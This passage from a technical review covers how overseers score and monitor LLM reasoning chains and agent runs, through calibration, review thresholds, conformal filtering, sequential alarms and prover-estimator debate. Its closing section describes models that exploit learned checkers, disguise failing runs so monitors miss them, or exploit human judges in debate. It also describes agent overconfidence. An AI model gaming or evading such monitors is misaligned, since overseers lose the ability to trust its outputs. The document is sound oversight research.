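*MiniCheck* (2024) found that splitting claims barely changed GPT-4's accuracy, although the extra checks made verification two to four times as expensive. On numerical claims, *QuanTemp* (2024) reported a 31.6% improvement from splitting with the models of the time. *Think Right, Not More* (2025), also on numerical claims, found that splitting made the results worse because some of the smaller questions led the model to side issues. Splitting also added little because sampling several lines of reasoning already covered different aspects of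 a claim.

The effect of splitting depends partly on the kind of claim. In *CREDENCE* (2026), splitting improved accuracy by 25.8 percentage points on complex scientific claims but by only 0.2 points on a dataset whose claims already stated single facts. The system took the majority verdict among the parts, so a sentence with two true parts and one false part would count as true. An older splitting method raised accuracy by 13.7 points on average over four datasets but lowered the area under the ROC curve by 0.078. Splitting can therefore improve yes-or-no verdicts while making the scores less useful for deciding which claims to check first.

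The evidence given for each part also matters. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues, 2026) studied 399 complex claims from social media, split into 1,169 parts. Splitting helped considerably when each part came with passages that people had selected for it, but it didn't help, and often did harm, when every part came with the same evidence for the whole claim. The main test also gave the model the correct verdict on each part, so its gains are an upper limit on what a real system could achieve.

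Akhter and colleagues then replaced the correct verdicts on the parts with a model's predictions. Mistakes did much less damage when the model had marked a part as unverified than when it had confidently called it true or false. This supports letting a scorer report ignorance separately from doubt, as belief functions do, instead of giving each part a single number.

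## Step scores against one forecast during agent runs

While an agent is working, an overseer can pause it, correct it or take over. To decide whether to intervene, the overseer needs to estimate from the steps so far whether the run will succeed. Lin and colleagues compared two such estimates. One is the running product of the agent's confidence in each step. The other is an end-to-end judgment, the agent's forecast at each step of whether the whole run will succeed.

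### What the step number already predicts

Either estimate is useful only if it predicts the outcome better than information that is already available, such as the number of steps so far. The step count can be highly informative because successful runs end while failing ones continue. On ALFWorld, a simulated household, Qwen3.5-9B averaged 16 steps with a 97% success rate on the easiest type of task, and 46 steps with a 14% success rate on the hardest. An agent still working at step 40 is probably failing, however confident it is. The fair baseline is therefore a forecast from the step number alone, which Lin and colleagues obtained by fitting a logistic model to the outcomes of other runs.

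The final length of a run would predict success even better, but an overseer doesn't know it while the run is in progress. In a test on HotpotQA questions with a limit of six steps, 201 of 300 runs ended after exactly three steps, and 77% of those succeeded, compared with 13% of the 15 runs that reached the limit. Adding the final length to the baseline raised its AUROC from 0.562 to 0.645. On ALFWorld, where failing episodes tend to run to the 50-step limit, the final length almost reveals whether an episode succeeded. For Qwen, adding it lowered the baseline's Brier score by about 0.165, from 0.168 to nearly zero.

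Testing a predictor "halfway through the run" can cause the same leak, because the halfway point isn't known until the run ends. In *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026) therefore test their predictors after a fixed number of turns.

A step's position can also inflate results for monitors that look for the step at which failure became unavoidable. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) found that always naming the last step was correct 67–96% of the time. On failures where replaying the run confirmed the decisive step, this rule did little better than chance.

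### The running product against the agent's forecast

Lin and colleagues tested both estimates on HotpotQA and ALFWorld. They measured expected calibration error (ECE) over all steps of all runs, comparing each estimate with the run's eventual outcome.

| Test | Estimate | Calibration error | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-32B | Agent's forecast | 0.125 | 0.251 | 0.591 |
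| | Running product | 0.084 | 0.226 | 0.630 |
| | Step number | 0.046 | 0.228 | 0.562 |
| ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-9B | Agent's forecast | 0.209 | 0.300 | 0.533 |
| | Running product | 0.193 | 0.221 | 0.732 |
| | Step number | 0.021 | 0.168 | 0.755 |
| ALFWorld, Llama-3.1-8B | Agent's forecast | 0.650 | 0.595 | 0.293 |
| | Running product | 0.093 | 0.109 | 0.662 |
| | Step number | 0.009 | 0.089 | 0.768 |

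On HotpotQA, the product did slightly better than the forecast on all three measures. But Lin and colleagues tested each estimate only against the step number, so they did not test whether this difference was significant. They made twelve comparisons with the step number, including some for other estimates. With twelve independent comparisons at the 5% level and no real differences, there would be a 46% chance of at least one false positive. They therefore applied Holm's correction, which requires the smallest p-value to be below 0.05/12, the next below 0.05/11, and so on, and stops at the first failure. Of the comparisons involving the product or the raw forecast, only the product's advantage over the step number in ranking remained significant.

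With Gemini 3.1 Pro on the same 300 questions, the agent was right more often (71.7% against 65.7%), but its forecast had twice the calibration error, at 0.248. Runs were so short and similar that the step number was useless for ranking them (AUROC 0.495). Both the forecast and the product ranked runs better, and these differences remained significant after correction. But their calibration errors were more than 0.2 higher than the baseline's, and their Brier scores were about 0.05 worse, a difference that also remained significant. An overseer who needed a probability would have done better to use roughly 72% for every run.

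The ranking result reversed on ALFWorld. For both models, the forecast was worse than the step number on all three measures, and every difference remained significant after correction. The product was also worse on all three for Llama. For Qwen, it gave worse probabilities but ranked about as well as the step number, perhaps because the product partly counts steps. If an agent gives every step a confidence of 0.9, the product after t steps is 0.9ᵗ, which ranks steps in the same order as the step number.

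Llama's forecast had an AUROC of 0.293, well below chance, so higher forecasts tended to go with failure. Lin and colleagues recalibrated it with isotonic regression, but this method couldn't correct the problem because it fits a curve from stated confidence to observed success that can never fall. When higher forecasts go with less success, the best such curve is nearly flat. The recalibrated forecast had almost no calibration error, but its Brier score of 0.098 was the same as that of a constant forecast of 0.11, the average success rate over all steps.

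These tests leave open whether step confidences could add information beyond the step number if a model learned how to combine them. Lin and colleagues included no learned combiners, such as Holistic Trajectory Calibration. The HotpotQA runs averaged about three steps, so multiplying step confidences could introduce little error. The evidence on long runs comes from two small models in one simulated environment.

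### Overconfidence late in a run

The overall figures do not show a change that occurs during the run. The table tracks Qwen2.5-32B's forecasts on HotpotQA step by step. The gap at each step is the average forecast minus the success rate of the runs that reached it.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Step 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that reached the step | 300 | 299 | 256 | 55 | 29 | 15 |
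| Success rate of those runs | 0.657 | 0.659 | 0.680 | 0.345 | 0.276 | 0.133 |
| Average forecast | 0.490 | 0.634 | 0.842 | 0.624 | 0.559 | 0.453 |
| Gap | −0.166 | −0.025 | +0.163 | +0.278 | +0.283 | +0.320 |
| Gap after recalibration | −0.072 | −0.027 | +0.014 | +0.263 | +0.316 | +0.414 |

The agent was underconfident at first and overconfident later. Its forecasts fell after step 3, but the success rate among the remaining runs fell faster because most successful runs had already ended. This pattern would appear if the agent judged how its search was going but ignored the fact that it was still searching at step 5.

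A single ECE hides the change because it groups forecasts by value, not by step. Suppose an agent makes 100 early forecasts of 0.60 in runs that succeed 80% of the time, and 100 late ones in runs that succeed 40% of the time. The combined success rate is 60% and the ECE is zero, although the early forecasts are 0.20 too low and the late ones 0.20 too high. Recalibrating all steps with one curve has the same weakness. On HotpotQA, it cut the calibration error from 0.125 to 0.028, but 855 of the 954 forecasts came from the first three steps, and the gaps between forecasts and success rates at late steps stayed as large as before or grew.

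Overconfidence also grew in the other three tests. In ALFWorld, the gap rose from −0.117 in the first ten steps to +0.420 in the last ten for Qwen, and from +0.301 to +0.832 for Llama. Llama's average forecast must therefore have been at least 0.83 in the last ten steps, up from roughly 0.6 in the first ten, while success became rare. Gemini's gap on HotpotQA rose from +0.245 to +0.608, though only 13 forecasts came from late steps. Most late steps belong to failing episodes, which probably explains much of the below-chance ranking.

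The step confidences in ALFWorld, by contrast, were too low throughout. They fell below the share of steps that didn't take the agent farther from its goal, and Qwen's gap widened from −0.225 to −0.311. An overseer therefore has to check the two kinds of confidence separately.

Newer models don't always become more overconfident about the outcome during a run. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EmbodiedMonitor*, gave eight models, including GPT-6.1-sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, 100 tasks in simulated indoor scenes where actions sometimes failed or earlier progress was undone. The models at first forecast nearly complete success. Their forecasts became more accurate but were generally still too high at the end. Their assessments of current progress got worse, and were 10.6 to 22.0 percentage points too high in later stages. Grouping may explain part of the difference from Lin and colleagues'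 results. Yang and colleagues divided each run into thirds, so short successful runs also contribute late forecasts, whereas steps 4 to 6 on HotpotQA come only from long runs.

The study also shows how a wrong step judgment affects the forecast. When a model reported progress that hadn't happened and left its forecast unchanged, its confidence in that forecast rose on average. When it revised the forecast instead, its estimate of final completion rose by 30.6 points while the forecast's accuracy fell by 27.3 points. Step scores and the overall forecast are therefore not independent checks on each other.

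### When confidence becomes informative

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Last Step Matters*, tracked confidence through much longer runs. Five open models with 27 billion to one trillion parameters answered questions from HLE and from BrowseComp and its Chinese counterpart, whose answers are hard to find on the web. Each model attempted every question eight times, with up to 80 tool calls per attempt. In runs of at least 11 steps, stated confidence had an average AUROC of no more than 0.60 halfway through, below 0.70 at 90% of the run, and 0.85 at the end. Token probabilities did worse throughout, and classifiers trained on five signals did no better than stated confidence alone.

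The study also allows a comparison of aggregation rules on finished runs. The AUROC, averaged over the 15 combinations of model and benchmark, was 0.84 for the last step's confidence, 0.82 for the highest, 0.71 for the mean and 0.69 for the lowest. Li and colleagues didn't test the product. The weakest-step rule probably does badly here because agents often abandon a line of search, and low confidence in an abandoned search is no reason to distrust an answer found another way.

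These changes of direction may also explain why early confidence predicts so little. A search for phrases such as "try a different approach" found at least one change in 87% of BrowseComp runs, with 8.5 per run on average. For GLM-4.7 on questions of medium difficulty, confidence had an AUROC of 0.539 just before the last change and 0.821 five steps after it. The pattern was the same for easy and hard questions. But steps after the last change are also closer to the end, when the agent has seen more evidence, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of changing direction.

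Another possible reason is the wording of the main prompt, which asked how likely the next action was to find valuable information, not how likely the final answer was to be right. Li and colleagues tried two prompts about the final answer with one model on two benchmarks and again found weak early prediction followed by a sharp rise.

Confidence was more informative early in runs on TerminalBench, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. Halfway through a run, the AUROC for three models was between 0.655 and 0.781. Agents changed direction less often on these tasks, perhaps because commands alter files and make it harder to start over.

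Flagging runs halfway through catches more failures than waiting until the end, but it also flags more successful runs. On the web and HLE questions, 62% of runs failed on average. Flagging runs with a confidence below 0.8 at the halfway point caught 62% of the failures, but only 68% of the flagged runs failed, which is little better than chance. At the end, the same threshold caught 46% of failures, and 95% of the flagged runs failed. Li and colleagues also compared two ways of acting on low confidence. Restarting after a low-confidence answer, with a warning that the answer was probably wrong, gave higher accuracy than making the agent pause and replan during the run, for a similar number of steps. This held for both models on all three benchmarks.

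A separate monitor may detect trouble earlier than the agent's own confidence does. GLM-5.1 monitored GLM-4.7's partial BrowseComp runs for patterns such as repeated failed searches. Halfway through the runs, the monitor's AUROC was 0.680, compared with 0.560 for the agent's confidence. At the end, the agent's confidence had the higher AUROC, at 0.933 compared with 0.806. Without a step-number baseline, it is unclear how much of the monitor's early advantage comes from longer runs having more failed searches to count.

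In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026), agents tended to distinguish successes from failures better when predicting before they started than in a standard review afterward, although the differences were not always significant. Some agents predicted a 77% success rate but succeeded 22% of the time. Asking agents to look for bugs instead of assessing the work gave the best calibration.

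### Hard tasks and failing attempts

A forecast made before the agent starts can only reflect how hard the task is for that agent. Most tests of monitors reward predicting task difficulty as much as detecting that a run is going wrong. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues give an example of two programming tasks that an agent attempted ten times each, solving one nine times and the other once. A predictor that scores each attempt by its task's failure rate has an AUROC of 0.90 over all 20 attempts, but 0.50 within either task, because all attempts at the same task get the same score.

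In large datasets, nearly all the pairs of attempts that AUROC compares come from different tasks. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues examined 80,036 attempts at coding tasks by three Llama models. After five turns, a predictor trained on the agents' behavior had an AUROC of 0.686 over all attempts but only 0.543 among attempts at the same task by the same model. After 20 turns, the figures were 0.746 and 0.653. In 67,074 attempts by Qwen3-Coder-480B, the AUROC within tasks stayed at about 0.50 for the first 20 turns.

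The step-number baseline controls for position but not for task difficulty, so a forecast could beat it just by reflecting which tasks are hard. That is enough for an overseer choosing which tasks to give the agent, but deciding whether to stop a particular attempt requires comparing it with other attempts at the same task.

In simulations with recorded runs and a fixed token budget, stopping doubtful attempts early increased the number of solved tasks only if the monitor's within-task AUROC was roughly 0.84 to 0.93. Existing early monitors reached 0.50 to 0.55. The requirement is high because stopping an attempt that would have succeeded loses a solved task. An overseer who mainly wants to prevent serious damage might accept more false alarms.

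### Training on the outcome

Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained agents to make better forecasts. At every step, Qwen2.5-7B chose an action and stated a confidence c that the episode would succeed. When the episode ended, each step earned a reward of 1 − (c − Y)², where Y is 1 for success and 0 for failure. If the true chance of success is p, the expected reward is

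1 − p(1 − p) − (c − p)²

which is highest when c equals p, so the agent gains nothing by exaggerating. In the main experiment, the agent trained on its own attempts at ALFWorld tasks with four variants of this reward, some of which also encouraged it to vary its confidence.

The ECE fell from 0.419 to between 0.053 and 0.115 after training, but most of this improvement came from learning that success was rare. Only 5.7% of all steps belonged to successful episodes, because failing episodes are much longer. A constant forecast of 0.057 would have an ECE near zero and a Brier score of 0.054, while the trained agents had Brier scores between 0.044 and 0.054. Ranking all steps by step number also worked better than ranking them by the trained confidence, with an AUROC of 0.827 to 0.845 compared with 0.742 to 0.799.

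The early steps are a better test of what the agent learned, because the step number predicts success no better than guessing there. In the first three steps, the AUROC of the agent's confidence rose from 0.689 to between 0.737 and 0.790. Among the 10% of early steps with the highest confidence, the success rate rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%. The agents' overall success rate stayed at about 20%.

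The improvement came from telling tasks apart. At the first step, before the agent had received any feedback, the AUROC rose from 0.562 to between 0.642 and 0.700. Among attempts at the same task, Hathidara found no reliable improvement in the early steps, though at most 20 tasks had both successful and failed attempts. The only sign of progress was in TextWorld, a set of text adventure games, where the AUROC within tasks rose by 0.070 over the first three steps on the tasks that could be compared before and after training. Even so, its average after training was near chance, at 0.506, and Hathidara couldn't rule out that the gain came from the agent stating its confidence in the required format more often.

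## Choosing which outputs to review, and with what guarantee

An overseer can use a chain-level estimate to decide whether to accept an output, review it or stop a run. The right threshold depends on what mistakes cost. Suppose a review of a turf quote takes £5 worth of someone's time, and a wrong quote that reaches a customer costs £100. If p is the chance that the quote is right, accepting it unreviewed costs (1 − p) × £100 on average. The overseer should therefore review when

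1 − p > cost of a review / cost of a missed error

which is 5% here. The four-step garden quote, with an estimate of 0.65, has an expected loss of £35 and clearly needs a review. If reviewers miss a fifth of the errors, a review prevents only 80% of the loss, and the limit rises to 6.25%.

The chatbot evaluator of Dang and colleagues sent judgments to a person when the product of the step confidences fell below 0.4. If that product were a calibrated probability, then by the same formula this threshold would suit an overseer who considers missing an error only 1.7 times as bad as having to do a review.

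Lin and colleagues describe a more general rule, under which a case goes to the reviewer when the model's expected loss exceeds the reviewer's expected loss plus a penalty for asking. The most doubtful cases aren't always the best ones to hand over, because the reviewer may also fail on them. Even when two agent runs have the same risk of failure, a quick question to the user might rescue one but not the other, if the other has already made an irreversible payment. A threshold on risk is the best rule only if the benefit of stepping in rises with the risk. For agents, that benefit is usually greatest before an irreversible action, when the risk estimates may still be poor.

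### The review load for 1,000 outputs

Suppose 100 of 1,000 outputs are wrong and the overseer wants to catch 90 of them. The number of reviews depends on the false-alarm rate, the share of correct outputs that the system flags. At 90% detection in the mathematics test by Mavi and colleagues, the trained scorer's false-alarm rate was 0.314 when it scored each step and 0.441 when it gave the whole solution one score. The table applies these rates to the 900 correct outputs.

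| | Lowest step score | Single score |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs flagged | 90 | 90 |
| Correct outputs flagged | 283 | 397 |
| Total reviews | 373 | 487 |
| Share of flagged outputs that are wrong | 24% | 18% |
| Share of accepted outputs that are wrong | 1.6% | 1.9% |

At £5 per review and £100 per missed error, using the step scores costs £2,865 in total, and using the single score costs £3,435. Reviewing everything would cost £5,000, and accepting everything would cost £10,000. If a missed error cost only £20, accepting everything would cost £2,000, slightly less than the £2,065 total for reviewing the 373 outputs flagged by the step scores.

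These rates count a solution as correct only if every step is right. When Mavi and colleagues counted only the final answer, the rates were 0.369 and 0.4385, which would mean about 422 and 485 reviews. The step scores still require 63 fewer reviews, although the two methods had almost the same AUROC on this label. An overseer who knows the required detection rate should therefore compare methods at that rate.

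Having fewer wrong outputs does not reduce the review load proportionally. If only 10 of the 1,000 outputs were wrong, the step scores would still flag about 320 outputs to catch 9 of the 10, because nearly all the flagged outputs would be correct.

A threshold that caught 90% of errors in a test may catch fewer in use, even if the scores are calibrated. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which 99% of runs score 0.005 and 1% score 0.5, both matching the true success rates. Among 100,000 runs, 495 low-scoring and 500 high-scoring runs succeed. An overseer who flags every score below 0.01 might expect to flag about 1% of the successful runs, but flags 495 of 995, or about half. Calibration fixes the success rate among flagged runs, which is different from the share of successful runs that are flagged.

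### Removing doubtful steps

Conformal prediction uses labeled past cases to set a threshold with a known error rate, even if the underlying scores are poor. Christopher Mohri and Tatsunori Hashimoto used it to delete doubtful claims from a model's answer until the rest was probably correct. Their method judges each claim separately, which works for a biography but can leave gaps in a calculation. In the garden example, it might delete the doubtful pond estimate but keep the final multiplication that depends on it.

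Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality*, require every remaining step to follow from the steps before it, the question and accepted background knowledge. Their method has four stages:

1. A language model splits the solution into claims and draws a graph of which claims rely on which.
2. Each claim gets a risk score. The model writes five other solutions, and a claim that appears in few of them is risky. One version averages this score with the median risk of the claims that depend on it.
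3. For each possible risk limit, the method keeps the claims within the limit, then deletes any claim that relies on a deleted one. A higher limit gives a longer solution.
4. For each labeled past solution, the method finds the lowest limit at which an error gets in. It then sets the limit for new solutions just below one of these values.

With 50 past solutions and a target error rate of 10%, the method uses the fifth-lowest value. A new solution's value is equally likely to take any of the 51 places in the ranking. An error gets through only if that value is among the lowest five, which has a probability of 5/51, or 9.8%.

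The calculation requires the past and new cases to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. Random draws from a single source meet this condition. Rubin-Toles and colleagues prove the lower limit on correctness without assuming a good graph of the logical dependencies, and need one only to show that the method isn't stricter than necessary. *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) is therefore only partly right to object that the method also assumes knowledge of the true dependencies. Rubin-Toles and colleagues do offer a way of labeling that takes less work but relies on the graph, so a bad graph could produce bad labels in practice.

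On competition mathematics problems, the method made 90% of the outputs free of errors while keeping close to 80% of the claims. When it made 85% of the outputs free of errors, it kept nearly 90% of the claims. The older method fell short of its targets under the stricter definition of correctness. The new method's shortened solutions were also a better starting point for a second attempt. With a target error rate of 5%, asking the model to complete them lowered its error rate from 28% to 10%, while asking it to complete the older method's solutions lowered it to 26%.

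An error-free output may still lack a correct final answer. At the 10% target, only 64% of the error-free outputs contained one, so an overseer would still have to deal with the rest. The guarantee also holds only on average across problems. If 80% of problems are easy and 20% are hard, outputs could be error-free 97.5% of the time on the easy ones and only 60% of the time on the hard ones, and the 90% average would still meet the target.

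### Certified soundness scores

*Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains* (You, Xue and colleagues, 2025) introduces ARES, a method that keeps the whole chain and scores each step using only earlier steps that seem sound. ARES starts with the facts given in the problem as its premises and goes through the steps in order. At each step, an entailment model estimates the probability that the premises support the new claim, and ARES adds the claim to the premises with that probability. It repeats the process N times and averages each step's probabilities.

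Suppose the entailment model gives the four garden steps their usual confidences when all earlier steps are kept, and 0 when any is missing. The average scores are then the running products of those confidences, 0.95, 0.855, 0.684 and 0.65, so they shouldn't be multiplied again. The product counts every step, but a step's average score need not fall because of a doubtful earlier step it doesn't depend on.

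The certificate covers the error from random sampling. To keep the estimates for all m steps within ε of their exact values with probability at least 1 − δ, the method needs

N ≥ log(2m/δ) / (2ε²)

For ten steps, a margin of 0.1 and a probability of 90%, this gives 265 repetitions. The number of model calls is lower because the method reuses results for identical sets of premises. Using only 17 repetitions changed the accuracy very little.

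However, the exact value is only what the entailment model would give on average. If that model accepts a false step with probability 0.95, more repetitions only make the estimate of that wrong value more precise. The method also assumes that something else has checked the starting facts. If the garden's dimensions count as given, the method won't detect that the model misread the plan.

You et al. tested how well the scores identify unsound steps. The table shows macro-F1, which combines precision and recall into one score for sound steps and one for unsound steps, then averages the two. The alternative is whichever of seven other methods scored best on each dataset.

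| Dataset | GPT-4o-mini: ARES | GPT-4o-mini: best alternative | Qwen3-4B: ARES | Qwen3-4B: best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRMBench | 0.640 | 0.643 | 0.636 | 0.675 |
| DeltaBench | 0.708 | 0.699 | 0.498 | 0.579 |
| ClaimTrees | 0.903 | 0.628 | 0.723 | 0.521 |
| CaptainCookRecipes | 0.633 | 0.589 | 0.517 | 0.601 |

ARES makes its large gains on ClaimTrees, a set of artificial proofs with a rule removed so that one bad step would invalidate later ones. On chains of up to 50 steps, ARES stayed at 0.89 or above while the other methods fell to between 0.30 and 0.40. On PRMBench and DeltaBench, which contain more natural reasoning, it did about as well as the best alternative with GPT-4o-mini and worse with the smaller model. The ARES paper notes that errors spread less in these chains and that the labels don't always mark the steps they affect.

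### Checking after every step

An overseer who checks an agent's run after every step has many chances to raise a false alarm. Sadhuka and colleagues' method limits the probability that a successful run ever triggers an alarm, however long the run lasts.

The method needs finished runs with known outcomes and divides them into two halves. With the first half, it trains a classifier for each step number to predict success from all the scores so far. If g is the predicted chance of success at step t and π is the overall success rate, the evidence of failure is

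M = [(1 − g) / g] × [π / (1 − π)]

M estimates how many times more common the observed scores are in failing runs than in successful ones. If 80% of runs succeed and the predicted probability of success has dropped to 0.2, M is 4 × 4 = 16.

If M were exact, a threshold of 1/α would be enough. In successful runs, M would start at 1 and its expected next value would always equal its current value, like a gambler's money in a fair game. A gambler who starts with £1 and can't go into debt has at most a 10% chance of ever reaching £10, however long the game lasts. By the same result, Ville's inequality, M would have at most probability α of ever reaching 1/α in a successful run.

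Because M is only an estimate, the method uses the second half of the data to set the threshold. It takes the highest M in each successful run and chooses a threshold high enough that, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than a fraction α of future successful runs will exceed it. The overall false-alarm rate is then at most α + δ. Sadhuka and colleagues split a 10% target into α = 0.09 and δ = 0.01. With that split, the method can raise an alarm only if the second half contains at least 49 successful runs.

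They tested it on six datasets with three agents, and it stayed within the chosen limit in every test. The table shows results on HotpotQA with a limit of 40%, which is higher than most overseers would accept.

| Method | False alarms | Failures caught |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score below 0.4 | 60% | 84% |
| Estimated M with Ville's inequality | 41% | 84% |
| Raw score with a threshold set on past runs | 12% | 36% |
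| E-valuator | 31% | 78% |

Part of the advantage over raw scores may come from the step number. The classifier for each step learns only from runs that reached that step, so it can reflect that longer runs fail more often.

The savings from stopping runs early were modest. On competition mathematics, the method used 84% of the tokens and kept 86% of the original accuracy. Skipping a random 16% of the problems would have saved about as many tokens and kept 84% of the accuracy. The best result on any dataset was keeping 90% of the accuracy while using 80% of the tokens.

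Limiting false alarms doesn't guarantee that the system catches any particular share of failures. Sadhuka and colleagues point out that an overseer who worries more about missed errors can swap the roles of successful and failing runs. The method then limits the share of failing runs that it wrongly accepts, but doesn't guarantee a limit on needless reviews.

### Debate over subclaims

In these three methods, the checker doesn't respond to the model that wrote the chain. In a debate, two models compete over whether a claim is true, and a person judges only a small part of the argument. But a model can split a false claim into parts so that nobody can find the false part. For example, a prover may claim that a very large number has no factors, divide the possible factors into ten ranges and claim that each range contains none. A quick test shows that the number does have a factor, but finding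 it may take an impractical amount of computation, so a critic who has to name the false range will usually fail.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) removes this burden. The opponent, called the estimator, only gives probabilities for the subclaims. The prover picks one subclaim to break down further and says whether its probability is too high or too low. If the prover is right about the direction, it earns a reward proportional to the estimator's error. In the last round, human judgment settles the remaining claim.

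In the factor example, the estimator can give each range a 0.9 chance of containing no factor. The prover can't find the faulty range either, so it will probably pick a sound one, where the estimate is off by only 0.1. As with step confidences, these probabilities alone don't determine the chance that all ten subclaims are true. The estimator has to give a joint distribution, which assigns a probability to every combination of answers and can represent the fact that exactly one subclaim is false. The computation grows exponentially with the number of subclaims, so each claim has to be split into only a few.

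The protocol also checks that the estimator's probabilities for the subclaims are consistent with its earlier probability for the claim they support. For an honest prover to win, small errors in the subclaims must not change the conclusion much. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument ρ-stable if its conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong whenever each subclaim's answer has at most a probability ε of being wrong, however the errors depend on each other. A proof that needs all ten of its steps has ρ = 10, because ten separate 1% risks can add up to 10%. If a conclusion depends on what most studies found, and two-thirds of them support it, ρ is 4, because a quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to remove the majority.

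Without stability, a dishonest estimator could reject a correct ten-step proof by giving every step 0.9 and claiming that exactly one is wrong. The prover could point only to an error of 0.1 in any one step. An honest estimator gives these same probabilities in the factor example, so the protocol can't distinguish the two cases and rejects both arguments. The protocol therefore needs stability to accept good arguments, but not to reject bad ones. An earlier version of the paper defined stability with conditional probabilities, which led to an error in the main theorem. The corrected definition uses the overall probability of each subclaim.

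The theorem concerns what training rewards on average, so it doesn't certify individual outputs. It also guarantees an honest prover an expected reward of only 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, where d is the depth of the debate. For ρ = 4 and d = 3, that is 1/256. Brown-Cohen and colleagues report no experiments, so we don't yet know whether training language models this way works.

### When the guarantees lapse

The conformal and sequential methods assume that new cases resemble the labeled ones. In the earlier example, if the share of hard problems rose from 20% to 50%, the share of error-free outputs would fall from 90% to 79% without any change in the method. A new model version or a different group of users could have the same effect. The ARES certificate still holds for new kinds of chains, but the entailment model may be less accurate on them.

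A model that adapts to the checker is a more serious problem. Lin and colleagues warn that training a model against a learned score favors outputs that exploit the score's errors. For example, the conformal method would give a low risk score to a model that learned to repeat the same wrong step in every solution. If failing runs came to look like successful ones, E-valuator could catch almost no failures while its false-alarm guarantee still held. Prover-estimator debate is designed for an adapting opponent, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating the estimator several times for each update of the prover. However, its guarantee depends on correct human judgment in the last round, and a model could learn to exploit systematic human mistakes.

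Label errors matter most when wrong outputs are rare. Mavi and colleagues used GPT-5 to label their data, and a manual check found that more than 96% of the labels were right. If 4% of the wrong outputs and 4% of the correct ones were mislabeled in the example with 1,000 outputs, 96 of the 100 wrong outputs would be labeled as wrong, along with 36 of the 900 correct ones. A system that catches 90% of these 132 outputs may miss 13, all of which could really be wrong. If it also misses the four wrong outputs labeled as correct, it catches only 83 of the 100.

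An overseer can detect such failures by reviewing a random sample of accepted outputs as well as the flagged ones, because the missed errors are among the accepted outputs. With the step scores in the example, a sample of 200 accepted outputs should contain about three errors, so finding ten would strongly suggest that the threshold no longer works.
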